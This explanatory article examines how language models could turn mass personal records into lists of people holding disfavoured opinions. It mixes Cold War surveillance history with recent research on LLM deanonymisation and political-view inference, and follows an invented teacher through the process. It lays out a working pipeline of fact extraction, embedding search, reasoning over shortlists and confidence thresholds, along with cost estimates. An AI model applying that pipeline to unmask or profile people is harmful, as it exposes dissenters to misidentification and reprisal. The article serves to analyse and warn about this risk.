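# Using AI to search personal data for people with disfavoured views: the surveillance risk and the safeguards

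## What does it mean to search personal data for people with disfavoured views?

Searching personal data for people with disfavoured views means going through records about a population to pick out those who have a particular opinion, belief or affiliation. A disfavoured view is a lawful one that those in power want to discourage or punish. The searcher may be a ministry, a police force, an army or an employer. Most of the records come from everyday activities unrelated to politics, such as paying for a coach ticket or carrying a phone. The practice is older than the computer, but it has drawn new attention because artificial intelligence can now read text for its meaning.

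This definition rests on a line between opinion and conduct that officials have long had trouble keeping. In 1924 the US Attorney General, Harlan Fiske Stone, tried to limit federal agencies to investigating illegal conduct, not "political or other opinions". One of his successors, Robert Jackson, warned in 1940 that "subversive", unlike "murder" or "larceny", had no fixed meaning, and that people in office tend to apply it to whoever wants to replace them. The Church Committee's *Intelligence Activities and the Rights of Americans* (1976), the report of a Senate inquiry into the US intelligence agencies, cites both men. It also quotes a witness who in 1970 had coordinated a push by those agencies for wider domestic powers, and who described how attention moves from "the kid with a bomb" to the kid with a picket sign, and then to the kid with the rival candidate's bumper sticker.

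### The records

Some records contain the content of a communication, which is the wording of a post, email, private message or letter to an official. Others consist of metadata, which is information about a communication other than its content. For a phone call, this is the two numbers and when the call began and ended. Phones and apps also produce location histories. Banks hold payment records, airlines and border agencies hold travel records, and governments keep files on tax, schooling, benefits and licences.

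Personal records can suggest someone's views even when they contain no stated opinion. For example, a phone's location data can place its owner at a rally or a mosque. Governments obtain some of these records by legal order and buy others from data brokers, companies that trade in personal data. The US government calls the records that are bought "commercially available information". According to Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole*, this includes data on location, browsing, financial transactions, social media posts and app use, and one military command bought access to location data from a Muslim prayer app with more than 98 million downloads.

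### Five steps, and one invented teacher

The practice has five steps: collecting records, linking them to people, searching them, inferring a view, and acting on the result. In an invented example, a provincial government plans to flood a valley for a reservoir, and an official in the governor's office wants to know which public employees oppose it. Marta Lind, a chemistry teacher in the district, has never spoken about the reservoir under her own name.

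The official's office already has the payroll. To collect more data, it buys a year of phone locations from a broker, copies the posts on a local discussion forum and gets a list of donors to a legal fund that is fighting the project. Nobody is looking for Marta at this point, and her records come in with everyone else's.

*Linking.* The location data is labelled with a device number and the forum posts with a pseudonym. One device is at Marta's payroll address at night. One forum user complains about marking chemistry homework and mentions a grandmother's house in the valley, and only one teacher in the district fits that description. Working out the real identity behind a pseudonymous account or a redacted record is called deanonymisation. A mistake here attributes a stranger's words to Marta, and there is no obvious way to catch it in the later steps.

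The official can *search* in two ways. A search by name starts from a known person's identifier, such as a name, phone number or email address. The official types "Marta Lind" and gets her file, but must already have some reason to think of her. A search by trait starts from a characteristic and returns the people who seem to have it. The official asks which teachers oppose the reservoir and gets a list of 140 people, including Marta, even if nobody in the office had heard of her before.

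Searching can involve *inferring* a view that a person never stated. Marta never wrote that she opposes the reservoir, but she wrote that she would miss the valley, her phone was in the village hall on the night of a public meeting, and somebody used her card to give a small sum to the legal fund. From this the official, or the software, concludes that she is an opponent. She may be, but she may also have gone to the meeting to hear the engineers, and her brother may have borrowed the card. The inference can also come before the search. A clerk can mark each person "for" or "against" as the records arrive, and the official can sort by that mark months later.

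*Acting.* The governor's office may pass Marta over for promotion, send the list to the school inspectors, or do nothing with it. She will probably not find out. The Church Committee saw this secrecy as the difference between covert intelligence work and older, open repression, whose victims at least knew what was happening and could go to court. Its examples of action include tax investigations that the Internal Revenue Service opened on political criteria, and an FBI list of people to be rounded up in a national emergency, which at one point held at least 26,000 names.

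### Why the starting point matters

A search by trait starts without a suspect and examines everyone in the data, including people it does not return, whereas a search by name reaches only people someone has thought to look up. Searching by trait is not sinister in itself. Police do it when they ask which customers bought a certain detonator, but that trait concerns conduct, and the search becomes troubling when the trait is a lawful opinion.

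Before the present wave of AI, most of the software that agencies used linked datasets by matching shared identifiers. Just Security gives the example of FALCON-SA, a tool made by the data-analysis company Palantir. The US immigration enforcement agency ICE uses it to link government and commercial records and find connections between people. Analysts also had to sort the material into categories before such tools could analyse it.

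A large language model (LLM) is an AI system trained on very large amounts of text that can read, summarise, classify and answer questions about any text it is given. Just Security argues that an analyst with an LLM can ask open questions about a whole dataset, such as who holds "unAmerican" views, who is likely to join a protest against ICE, or who might organise an anti-abortion rally. It also grants that the same ability may well be useful for ordinary intelligence work.

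It is possible to search for people by trait without AI, but only if somebody has written the trait down in a form that a clerk or a machine can sort. Three Cold War programmes give some idea of how much work recording it took.

### The Army's punch cards

In the 1960s US Army intelligence watched civil rights and anti-war groups because the Army thought it might have to put down riots. Just Security puts the programme at some 1,500 agents, with files on at least 100,000 Americans, and the Church Committee also estimates 100,000. The Senate Subcommittee on Constitutional Rights, in *Army Surveillance of Civilians* (1972), counted about 1,200 agents in some 300 offices. That count leaves out agents from units outside the Army Intelligence Command, which may explain the gap. Not all of the 1,200 watched dissenters full time. The command mainly checked people for security clearances, and the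 Defense Department maintained that the command spent less than five percent of its effort on domestic intelligence. The subcommittee's staff thought that figure was too low and pointed out that the Washington office alone had more than 20 agents doing this work full time.

The files grew through a series of small clerical tasks. An agent at a march or a church meeting telephoned the local office. A duty agent there wrote up the call as a "spot report" of six or fourteen set paragraphs and sent it by teletype to Fort Holabird in Maryland. Analysts at Fort Holabird sorted the reports, summarized the important ones, and had the summaries copied onto punch cards for the computer. In 1969 they received 1,200 spot reports a month.

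In 1970, Fort Holabird also had a computer file on individuals. Its code book had codes for 257 occupations, 770 organisations and 13 categories of ideology, including "leftist", "rightist" and "pro-U.S." The subcommittee's staff concluded that, once people had entered the codes, the computer could produce lists of dissenters by name, address, organisation and ideology. This was a search by trait, but people had to infer the traits themselves beforehand.

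The computer files covered rather few people. The Fort Holabird print-out listed about 4,000. A second file, at Fort Monroe in Virginia, described the beliefs and activities of nearly 5,500 people in 2,269 pages, though some of them may also have been on the Fort Holabird list. Together the two files covered about a tenth of the 100,000 people on whom the Army is supposed to have kept files. The true share may have been higher, because one volume of the Fort Monroe file was missing and the staff suspected that someone had heavily edited the Fort Holabird file before handing it over. The total of 100,000 is also uncertain, since a single regional headquarters in Texas reported the equivalent of 100,000 file cards on "personalities of interest". But a large part of the collection evidently stayed on paper, where finding everyone with a given opinion meant reading the cards.

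The coding was also poor, and the staff called the Army's effort "data rich and theory poor". Of 3,398 entries that the staff examined in the Fort Holabird file, 2,455 had no comment explaining why the person was listed. The most common comment in the rest was that the person subscribed to *The Bond*, an underground newspaper critical of the military. The Fort Monroe file graded people on their "character" and on their "effectiveness" as leaders, but the Defense Department could find no record of how analysts had assigned the grades.

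### Operation CHAOS

The CIA began Operation CHAOS in August 1967, after President Johnson pressed the agency to find out whether foreign powers were behind the unrest at home. *Special Operations Group*, a chapter in the report of the Rockefeller Commission, which examined the CIA's domestic activities for the president in 1975, gives the operation's totals for six years. CHAOS compiled some 13,000 files, 7,200 of them on American citizens, and entered the names of more than 300,000 people and organisations in a computer index. Its staff, which eventually numbered 52, sent 3,000 memoranda to the FBI and 37 to high officials. The CIA repeatedly told the White House that it could find no significant foreign connection, and each time it faced a demand to look harder.

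The gap between 300,000 names and 7,200 citizens' files suggests a limit on what the staff could manage. A congressional report quoted by Privacy SOS, a civil liberties website, describes how staff extracted every name from every incoming paper and entered it in a computer system called HYDRA. If a report on one person mentioned others, staff entered their names too. A clerk could copy a name without deciding anything about the person, so the index could grow very large. An officer could search it by name to find which documents mentioned a given student, but somebody had to read those documents to learn what the student believed.

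### The Stasi

East Germany's Ministry for State Security, the Stasi, went furthest in meeting the need for labour by recruiting more people. By 1988 it had about 91,000 full-time employees and 189,000 unofficial collaborators, according to the BStU, the German agency that took charge of its records after 1990. That was roughly one employee or collaborator for every sixty people in a country of some 16 million.

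The Stasi left 111 kilometres of files, according to the Bundesarchiv, Germany's federal archive. The BStU's *About the Archives* says that about 51 kilometres came from the ministry's own archive and have an index by person. The other 60 or so came out of working offices in 1989 and 1990, mostly in no order, and archivists have since had to index them by person and subject. The NZ Herald reports that finding anything in the files requires a card index of 39 million cards. An index by person lets an officer quickly look up a named neighbour, but it is much less help in finding everyone in Leipzig who has doubts about the party, unless a colleague has already read the reports and kept a list.

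### Staff as a limit

The cost of labour limited these programmes, and in the Army's case so did former agents who disclosed what it was doing. *Spies Among Us*, in The American Scholar, recounts that Christopher Pyle, a former captain in Army intelligence, described the domestic programme in *The Washington Monthly* in January 1970. The Senate subcommittee's chairman wrote that neither Congress nor the Pentagon's civilian leaders had any routine means of reviewing the programme until former agents came forward that year. The more people a surveillance programme employs, the more possible witnesses it has, though those people may also believe in the programme. When the order came to destroy the files, a lieutenant in Minneapolis hid about 50 pounds of them at the bottom of a security container.

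There are now too many records for any staff to read. According to Just Security, several branches of the US military have reportedly bought access to a database of internet traffic that adds more than 100 billion records a day. Fort Holabird's analysts had 1,200 reports a month. Contractors already offer the US government tools that scan millions of posts and use AI to summarise what they find, according to Brookings' *How AI can enable public surveillance* (2025). In the Army's system, a person had to read each report and choose its code before a machine could sort people by what they thought. AI could remove the need for staff to do that reading.

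## How can a language model turn mass records into a list of people?

Software could search large collections of records long before language models existed, but it mostly matched characters. A keyword search returns every text that contains a chosen word. If the official in the invented province searches the valley forum for "reservoir", the results will include a plumber asking about a pump but leave out Marta Lind, who wrote only that she would miss the valley. Tools that match identifiers, such as Palantir's FALCON, have a similar limit. According to documents obtained by EPIC, a US privacy group, FALCON links phone numbers, GPS data and social network data. These links can show that two people phoned each other every evening, but not what they think.

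Machine learning had begun to ease this limit before agencies adopted LLMs. The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) privacy assessment of RAVEn, an ICE analysis system, describes a tool that extracts people, businesses, vehicles, phone numbers and addresses from the free text of investigators' reports and connects them. These are still identifiers, but an LLM can also process the sentence around a name. Just Security points out that LLMs can interpret colloquial or allusive language and draw together thousands of documents, whereas earlier tools could read communications only in isolation. If neighbours called the reservoir "the governor's bathtub", most keyword lists would miss the reference, but an LLM probably would not.

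Turning a mass of text into a list of names takes four steps: extracting facts, searching for similar meanings, reasoning over a shortlist, and setting a confidence threshold. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) used these steps to identify the people behind pseudonymous accounts. Its experiments measured how well AI can link records to people. They did not test how well it can find people with a given opinion, but such a search can follow the same steps, using a description of an opinion instead of a description of a person.

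### Extracting facts from free text

The model receives everything one person has written and returns a short summary of who that person is. It might reduce a few hundred posts under Marta's pseudonym to a dozen facts, such as that she is a chemistry teacher in her forties, that her grandmother's house is in the valley, and that she has a low opinion of the governor. In experiments on Reddit, a discussion site, Lermen and colleagues used one model to discard comments that revealed nothing new about the author and another to condense the rest into lasting traits. The traits covered home town, job and hobbies, but also political and religious views, since these help to tell people apart.

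A system built only to identify people can thus also record their opinions. Unlike the Army's code book, a model's summary needs no fixed list of ideologies, and it may already answer a question that nobody had thought of when the records came in. It may also contain guesses. In one of the experiments, the profiles mixed what users had stated with what the model had inferred. Unless a summary marks which details were inferred, an official reading it later cannot tell.

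### Finding similar meanings

To compare a million summaries, the software converts each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the idea. Suppose that "I oppose the reservoir" becomes (4, 1), "they will drown my grandmother's orchard" becomes (3, 2), and "the reservoir pump needs a new valve" becomes (1, 5). A common measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between two lists:

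cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The top line multiplies the lists number by number and adds up the products, and the bottom line multiplies their lengths. For the opponent query and the orchard sentence, this gives 14 / (√17 × √13), or about 0.94, where 1 means the lists point in exactly the same direction. For the opponent query and the pump sentence, it gives 9 / (√17 × √26), or about 0.43. The orchard sentence ranks far higher even though it shares no word with the query. The official can therefore search by describing an opinion instead of listing words, which also makes it easy to get round rules about permitted search terms.

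The comparison is simple arithmetic, so it is fast even for very large collections, but it is crude because embeddings tend to capture topic better than stance. "I oppose the reservoir" and "I support the reservoir" usually lie close together, so a search for opponents will also return some supporters. Lermen and colleagues found a similar weakness when they matched the earlier and later halves of Reddit users' histories. The right person was the closest match only about 60 percent of the time, but was among the 15 closest about 80 percent of the time. The similarity score was also little better than chance at separating users who had a match from those who did not.

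*Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?* (2026) reports that an attacker using embeddings without a reasoning step could re-identify at least one conversation for 50 to 75 percent of users in a collection of chats with coding assistants, but for only about 10 percent in WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations. Both figures assume a false acceptance rate of 10 percent. That error rate may be tolerable with a few hundred candidates, but in a search of a million people, the wrong names could far outnumber the right ones.

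### Reasoning over a shortlist

Embeddings cut the collection down to a shortlist, which an LLM can then read in full. In the reservoir case, the LLM would separate the people who dread the flood from those looking forward to the sailing club. Reading costs much more than comparing lists of numbers, so the LLM is used only on the shortlist. Lermen and colleagues had a cheaper model choose one candidate from the shortlist, or none, and a stronger model check the choice.

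An LLM can also identify people by combining clues that would mean little separately. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) tested this on search histories that the internet company AOL released in 2006 with users' names removed. The researchers chose 40 histories that kept returning to the same places, jobs or interests, excluding people who had searched for their own names. They gave these histories to an AI agent, a model that can carry out a series of steps by itself, with web access. For 10 of the 40, the agent found a name that the researchers could confirm from public evidence. In one case, the clues were searches about a specialised profession, some local institutions and a few venues. No single clue identified the person, but only one person in the public records fitted all of them. Because the researchers had picked promising histories from about 1.6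 million, the result doesn't show what share of all users an agent could name.

### Setting a confidence threshold

The model gives each proposed match a confidence score, and the operator decides how high a score must be for a person to go on the list. A high threshold favours precision (the share of flagged people who have the trait searched for) over recall (the share of people with the trait whom the search finds), so the list is short, with few mistakes but many omissions. A low threshold does the reverse. Setting the threshold is a policy decision, although it can look like a technical one. An official who only wants to make an example of some opponents can set it high, while one who is afraid of missing anybody will set it low and accept that many people on the list will not have the trait.

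How much confidence scores help depends on the model. Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, asked AI agents to identify the people behind 822 invented interviews, each based on public facts about a real person. For the six strongest set-ups, keeping only the answers the model marked as high-confidence raised precision from 18–45 percent to 89–97 percent. But the same cut-off does not suit every model. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, answers marked "very high" were right 97 percent of the time, while those marked "high" were right only 44 percent of the time.

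An operator therefore has to test a threshold on people for whom the right answer is known. Researchers can do this because they design their tests with people whose identities they already know. The governor's official has no list of actual opponents to check the results against, and may accept the model's confidence without question.

### The Hacker News experiments

Lermen and colleagues needed people whose identity they could verify, so they used accounts that were not secret. These belonged to 338 users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, who had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles. An LLM removed names, links and other direct identifiers from a summary of each user's posts, and the researchers gave the summary to an agent that could search the web. The agent correctly identified 226 of the 338 users, or 67 percent. It gave 25 wrong names and declined to answer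 in 86 cases, so 90 percent of the names it gave were correct. Each profile cost between $1 and $4.

It did less well with two other groups. Among 25 Reddit users who posted about academic subjects, it named 13 correctly and 5 wrongly. Among 36 people who asked for career advice in a software forum, it found only 9, with one mistake. The researchers suggest that many of these users discussed ordinary software topics and never mentioned an employer or a project that would set them apart.

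In the larger test, the researchers started with 987 people's LinkedIn profiles and tried to find each person's Hacker News account among about 89,000. For comparison, they adapted an older method that two computer scientists had designed to re-identify Netflix customers from their film ratings. The adapted version reduced each person to yes-or-no answers on 332 attributes, such as employers, cities and programming languages, and gave rare attributes more weight. The table shows the share of the 987 people whom each method found at two levels of precision.

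| Method | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|
| Older attribute matching | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Embeddings only | 26.3% | 4.4% |
| Embeddings, then brief reasoning | 55.0% | 36.0% |
| Embeddings, then extended reasoning | 54.2% | 45.1% |

At 99 percent precision, the older method found about one person, while the full method found about 445, with four or five wrong matches. Most of that gain came from the reasoning step. Lowering the required precision to 90 percent would add about 90 correct matches and about 55 wrong ones.

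The figure of 0.1 percent understates the older method, which was not designed for that kind of data. Ko and colleagues also tested it on the original Netflix ratings, where it had to pick one customer out of 1,000 from a few slightly altered ratings. Given eight ratings, it succeeded at least 98 percent of the time, and an agent running on GPT-5 did hardly any better. Given only two, the GPT-5 agent succeeded 79.2 percent of the time, compared with 56.0 percent for the older method, or 60.2 percent when the method tolerated larger mismatches in dates. An agent running on Claude 4.5 succeeded only 53.3 percent of the time. AI was most useful when the data was free text or the evidence was thin, and it added little when the records were neat and plentiful. It also saved the labour of designing a method for each new dataset, since the agents were given only general instructions in plain language.

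### How far the results carry over

Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that the people in these tests were easier to find than most, because somebody who links an account to a LinkedIn profile may not care much about anonymity and has probably left more clues than somebody who does. They also tested the agent on interviews with scientists that the AI company Anthropic had published after redacting parts to protect the participants. The agent appears to have identified 9 of the 33 scientists who discussed their past research, a much lower share than on Hacker News, partly because the model sometimes refused the task.

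Someone who posts often under a stable pseudonym is also much more exposed than someone who comments twice a year. The researchers matched Reddit users across different film forums using only the films they discussed. At 90 percent precision, they correctly matched 3.1 percent of users who had discussed one film in both sets of posts, and 48.1 percent of those who had discussed ten or more in both.

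The task gets harder only gradually as the pool of candidates grows. In the LinkedIn test, recall at 90 percent precision fell from 68.3 percent with 1,000 candidates to 55.2 percent with 89,000. Extending this trend, the researchers project recall of about 45 percent with a million candidates.

The bigger difficulty is that in the main tests everybody had a match to find. In practice, many of the people an agency looks for will have no account in the pool, and each of them is another chance for a false match. Lermen and colleagues give a formula for the effect:

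precision = πT / (πT + πM + (1 − π)F)

Here π is the share of targets who have a true match. Among those targets, T is the share the method matches correctly and M is the share it matches to the wrong account. F is the share of targets without a match for whom it still names somebody. Suppose T is 50 percent and M and F are both 1 percent. If every target has a match, precision is 98 percent. If one in ten has a match, precision drops to 83 percent. If only one in a hundred does, it drops to 33 percent, so two thirds of the same method's answers are wrong.

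An operator can respond by raising the threshold. The researchers estimate that if only one target in 10,000 had a match, their method would still find about 9 percent of the matchable people at 90 percent precision. To be that precise, the method could wrongly name no more than about one in a million of the people who have no match, but the test included only 5,000 such people. One false match among them would have lowered the estimated precision to about 4 percent. The method made no such mistake in 5,000 tries at a strict setting, which is impressive but too small a test to establish a rate of one in a million.

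The tests may also understate what a government could do, because they used public data and models from early 2026 or before. In the October 2026 experiments by Wen and Li, the five best set-ups each named between 47 and 48 percent of the interviewees. Two of the five ran on open-weight models, which anybody can download and run without the developer's supervision. These figures do not describe the general population, because everyone in the test had disclosed facts about themselves online. The agents had most difficulty getting the right person into their search results, which even the best set-up did for only 53 percent of the interviews. Once the right person appeared there, the agent named them 91 percent of the time. A government agency with tax, school and address records would probably have less trouble finding the right person than an agent that can only search the web.

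Removing names from the text gave limited protection. Wen and Li took 143 interviews in which at least one set-up had identified the interviewee, and used standard software to mask the names of people, places and organisations. At least one set-up still identified the interviewee in 85 percent of them, because a job description, a project and a span of years can be enough.

### What the reading would cost

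Suppose an agency holds 50,000 tokens of text on each of a million people, or 50 billion tokens in total. A token is a word or a piece of one, and 50,000 tokens make about 37,500 English words. The prices below are for input, the text a model reads. *99 posts tagged "llm-pricing"* (Willison, 2026) listed them in November 2026, except for the first row, which comes from the price list OpenAI published in September. Batch processing gives customers a discount for accepting a delay.

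| Model | Price per million tokens | Cost of reading 50 billion |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna, in batches | $0.05 | $2,500 |
| GPT-6 Luna, Claude Haiku 5.5 or Muse Ember | $0.10 | $5,000 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $2 | $100,000 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 | $400,000 |

A person reading 250 words a minute would need two and a half hours for each file, or 2.5 million hours for all of them. That is about a year's full-time work for 1,250 people, close to the number of agents the Senate subcommittee counted in the Army's programme. At $20 an hour, the reading would cost $50 million, ten thousand times what the cheap models would cost at their ordinary price.

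These prices go out of date quickly. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) reported in July that OpenAI was cutting the price of its cheapest model by roughly 80 percent, to $0.20 per million tokens. That model's successor cost half as much by late September. The price of reading the million files with OpenAI's cheapest model therefore fell from around $50,000 to $5,000 in about two months. An agency that does not want to send its records to an AI company can use an open-weight model. Doubleword's *DeepSeek V4 Flash* lists one at $0.05 per million tokens in batches, and that model was among the six strongest set-ups in the interview test. The agency could also run the model on its own machines and pay for hardware and electricity instead.

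The agency can combine a cheap model with a better one. If a $0.10 model reads everything and an $8 model rereads the most promising one percent, the second pass adds $4,000. Later questions can cost even less if the cheap model also writes a 500-token summary of each person, which costs about $250 in total at $0.50 per million tokens of output. An agency that asked about the reservoir in March could then ask about the teachers' union in April by running the cheap model on all million summaries for about $50, provided that the summaries include the relevant details.

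The calculation leaves out most of the work such a programme would involve. The agency has to acquire the records, by law or by purchase, and remove duplicates, automated accounts and text in the wrong format. Software must also convert phone locations and card payments into a form a model can use. Many people's records come to far less than 50,000 tokens, but models that reason at length produce extra text, which the customer also pays for. Willison warns that models can use very different numbers of tokens on the same problem, so the price per token is only a rough guide to the cost.

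Linking accounts to real people may cost more than all the reading. Lermen and colleagues paid $1 to $4 per profile for their web-searching agent, and at that rate a million pseudonymous accounts would cost $1 million to $4 million. An agency could instead narrow the field first and try to identify only the 10,000 account holders who seem most hostile, for $10,000 to $40,000. Having people check those 10,000 names for ten minutes each would take nearly 1,700 hours, and an agency short of staff can skip this step.

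## How accurately can AI tell what a person believes?

A model's guess about a person's opinion is harder to check than its guess about who owns a pseudonymous account, which has a definite answer. The main authority on an opinion is the person who holds it, and that person may be undecided, change their mind or lie. Research on the subject is also thin. According to *Position* (2025), a paper on the privacy risks of LLMs, work on inferring personal attributes from indirect evidence makes up 5.8 percent of published research in the field.

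In 2013, before LLMs, Michal Kosinski, David Stillwell and Thore Graepel showed that Facebook likes could predict private traits. Methods at the time usually had to learn from many people whose traits the researchers already knew. LLMs don't need such examples. In 2024 Staab and colleagues showed that LLMs could work out a writer's location or occupation from ordinary conversation.

### Guessing a party from ordinary posts

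In *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model could tell Republicans from Democrats by what they wrote online, even when the subject was music or cars. Some of the writers came from Debate.org, where 3,511 users had declared themselves Republicans or Democrats, in almost equal numbers. The others came from Reddit, where users do not state a party. The researchers picked 1,000 people whose comments were well received in a conservative forum and 1,000 whose comments were well received in a Democratic one, and assumed that each person shared the forum's politics. Five of the researchers checked this assumption on 50 comments, and their majority verdict matched the assumed party 92 percent of the time. The team then gathered up to 100 recent comments that each person had written elsewhere on Reddit. Removing comments that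 were too short or too long left 1,992 people.

Two models read the texts: OpenAI's GPT-4o, and Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model from Meta. For each text, the model had to name a party and give its confidence on a scale from 1 to 5. A "text" was everything a user had argued in one debate, or all of a user's comments in one Reddit forum. The researchers scored the answers by F1, which combines precision and recall in one number:

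F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A perfect result scores 1, and the score drops sharply if either precision or recall is low. Lee and colleagues calculated F1 for each party and took the average. With two groups of equal size, random guessing scores about 0.5, and a score of 0.8 means that the model is right about roughly four people in five. These were GPT-4o's scores:

| What GPT-4o judged | Debate.org | Reddit |
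|---|---|---|
| A single text on any topic | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| A person, from non-political texts | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| The same, after stricter removal of political content | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| A person, from political texts | 0.75 | 0.83 |

A single text gave only a weak hint. The scores for a person are higher because the researchers combined that person's texts and counted only the judgements in which the model was most confident. One revealing comment can therefore determine the result, even if the person also wrote fifty bland ones. On Reddit, this method raised the score for non-political texts from 0.61 to 0.80. GPT-4o did little better than guessing when it reported the lowest confidence, but scored above 0.8 when it reported the highest.

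The score of 0.80 is somewhat inflated because GPT-4o had sorted the forums into political and non-political ones by their descriptions, and it classed some political forums as non-political. It put "MarchAgainstNazis" under "Society" and "climateskeptics" under "Science". When the researchers trained a separate classifier to filter out the remaining political content and tested the models on half of the users, the score was 0.72. It was 0.69 in another run that split the data into five parts and scored each separately, perhaps because the model then had fewer texts for each person. Llama, which can run on an ordinary computer, did worse than GPT-4o on single texts but scored 0.75 on the filtered Reddit posts.

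On Debate.org, arguments about religion revealed a writer's politics almost as well as arguments about politics did, while arguments about sport, fashion and films revealed much less. GPT-4o was more confident about texts with words such as "abortion" and "tax", but also about those that mentioned Tesla or Taylor Swift. Democrats and Republicans wrote "minimum wage" about equally often, so the model must have drawn on what they said about it, not just on how often each party used the phrase.

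Older classifiers trained on labelled examples scored at best about 0.61 on single Debate.org texts and 0.58 on single Reddit texts. GPT-4o scored modestly higher without being given any examples. This matters because an official who wants to sort people by a newly unpopular opinion will not have thousands of labelled examples to train a classifier on.

Lee and colleagues point out that their subjects were more willing than most people to signal their politics, and that all the material was in English and about American parties. Political views may be easier to infer in the United States than elsewhere, because so many American tastes and habits are associated with a party.

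### What newer models can do

Both models in this test are now old, and the version of GPT-4o dates from August 2024. Tests of newer models have used somewhat different tasks. *Open-Weight LLMs Are Often Competitive with Commercial APIs* (Hilbig, 2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 34 tasks that involved classifying political texts. The best model for each task scored 0.95 at telling whether a tweet was for or against Brett Kavanaugh, the Supreme Court justice, and 0.80 at judging a statement's attitude to Donald Trump. Five of the nine models ran on a single laptop, and the best of these trailed the best commercial model by only 0.015 on average. These tasks were easier than guessing a person's party from a comment about cars, because the texts were about the person or policy in question.

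The advertisements people see are weaker evidence. In *When Ads Become Profiles*, Chen, Tag and colleagues (2025) gave a model descriptions of more than 435,000 advertisements that Facebook had shown to 891 Australians, and asked it to pick each person's preferred party from five options. It was right 41.6 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for random guessing. Its average F1 score across the options was only 0.26, which suggests that it mostly recognised supporters of the more common parties. On 100 short browsing sessions, GPT-5 scored 25 percent, the same as the average human judge, while the older Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 32 percent. With so few sessions, the difference between the models could easily be due to chance, but there is no sign that a newer model could infer much more from so little evidence.

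An official may also want to know what people think about something they have never mentioned. Researchers have tested whether AI can predict this by using "digital twins", in which an LLM is given facts about a real person and answers new questions as that person would. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) built twins from people's answers to more than 500 questions, then compared the twins' answers with the people's own on 164 new measures. The correlation averaged 0.20, which is weak. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match and random answers score 0.63, the twins scored 0.748, while a model given only 14 demographic facts about each person, including party and ideology, scored 0.746.

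The 500 answers thus added almost nothing to that measure of accuracy, though they raised the correlation from 0.15 to 0.20. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) cites a more favourable study, in which twins built from interviews scored 0.83 on a standard American survey, against 0.74 for demographics alone. A score of 1 would mean that the twins matched people's answers as well as people match their own earlier answers. Peng and colleagues object that the interviews may have covered the same topics as the survey. If Marta Lind has never written about the teachers' union, a model's answer about her view of it may reflect little more than what chemistry teachers her age tend to think.

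### Why a balanced test says little about a rare view

Lee and colleagues tested only Republicans and Democrats, in equal numbers. In a real search, most people may not hold the view being searched for, and the AI can wrongly flag them, just as deanonymisation can wrongly match people who have no matching account.

Suppose an agency searches the records of 1,000,000 people, of whom 0.5 percent, or 5,000, hold a disfavoured view. Its system catches 90 percent of them and wrongly flags 5 percent of everyone else. It correctly flags 4,500 people. But 5 percent of the other 995,000 is 49,750, so its precision is

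4,500 / (4,500 + 49,750) = 8.3%

About eleven of every twelve people on the list do not hold the view. If the agency had tested the same system on 1,000 people with the view and 1,000 without, it would have flagged 900 correctly and 50 wrongly, and might have reported a precision of 95 percent. The difference comes entirely from the base rate, the share of the population searched that holds the view.

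The hypothetical system is also more accurate than the one Lee and colleagues tested. GPT-4o's best result on non-political Reddit posts was roughly four in five correct. A system that correctly classified four in five people who hold the view, and four in five who don't, would flag 4,000 people correctly and 199,000 wrongly, a precision of 2 percent.

Hilbig's results include a real case of the same problem. In one task, models had to find populist rhetoric in 500 sentences from Italian party manifestos, and most of the sentences contained none. The best model classified about 90 percent of the sentences correctly but had an F1 score of only 0.46. Those two figures imply that it correctly identified 20 populist sentences and made 48 mistakes, some of them misses and some false alarms. Calling the model "90 percent accurate" would be true but could easily mislead a buyer of surveillance software.

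The agency can improve its list by setting a stricter threshold or by reviewing the flagged people a second time. The stricter threshold in the table is assumed to catch only half of the people who hold the view but wrongly flag 0.1 percent of the rest. In the second reviews, the reviewer is assumed to keep 90 percent of the correct flags.

| Method | Correct flags | False flags | Precision | People with the view missed |
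|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original system | 4,500 | 49,750 | 8.3% | 500 |
| Stricter threshold | 2,500 | 995 | 72% | 2,500 |
| Second review passes 5% of false flags | 4,050 | 2,488 | 62% | 950 |
| Second review passes 50% of false flags | 4,050 | 24,875 | 14% | 950 |

With the stricter threshold, more than a quarter of the people on the list still don't hold the view. For the list to be 90 percent correct and include half of the people who hold the view, the system could wrongly flag only about one in 3,600 of those who don't.

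A second review helps most when its errors differ from those of the first. Running a similar model over the same posts may well repeat many of the original errors, because both models can take the same sarcastic post literally. A person who looks for fresh evidence would do better, but spending ten minutes on each of the 54,250 flagged people would take about 9,000 hours, or four and a half years of full-time work for one person.

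Officials can also improve precision without changing the software, by searching a group in which the view is common. Suppose 2,000 public employees work near the valley and 30 percent of them oppose the reservoir. The original system would flag 540 opponents and 70 others, a precision of 89 percent. A low base rate therefore gives some protection to people who hold a rare view in a large population, but not to those whose job, address or religion already puts them in a group that officials suspect.

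Even the list with a precision of 8.3 percent could be useful to an official. It narrows a million files to about 54,000 while keeping nine tenths of the people sought, and those on it are more than 16 times as likely to hold the view as people in the general population. That might be enough for an agency choosing whom to watch more closely, but if the agency fired everyone on the list, it would punish 49,750 people for an opinion they do not hold.

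### Mistakes nobody can count

All these calculations assume that a person either holds the view or does not, but the targets of political searches are often vaguer. In Hilbig's tests, the best scores for detecting incivility in political tweets ranged from only 0.56 to 0.68, far below those for attitudes to Kavanaugh. This may be partly because human readers disagree about what is uncivil, and a model cannot reliably match a standard that people do not share. "Disloyal" and "unAmerican" are at least as vague. A model asked to find disloyal teachers will probably still produce names, and the official who ordered the search can broaden the definition to include them. Marta could show that she gave no money to the legal fund, but she would probably struggle to disprove a charge as vague as disloyalty.

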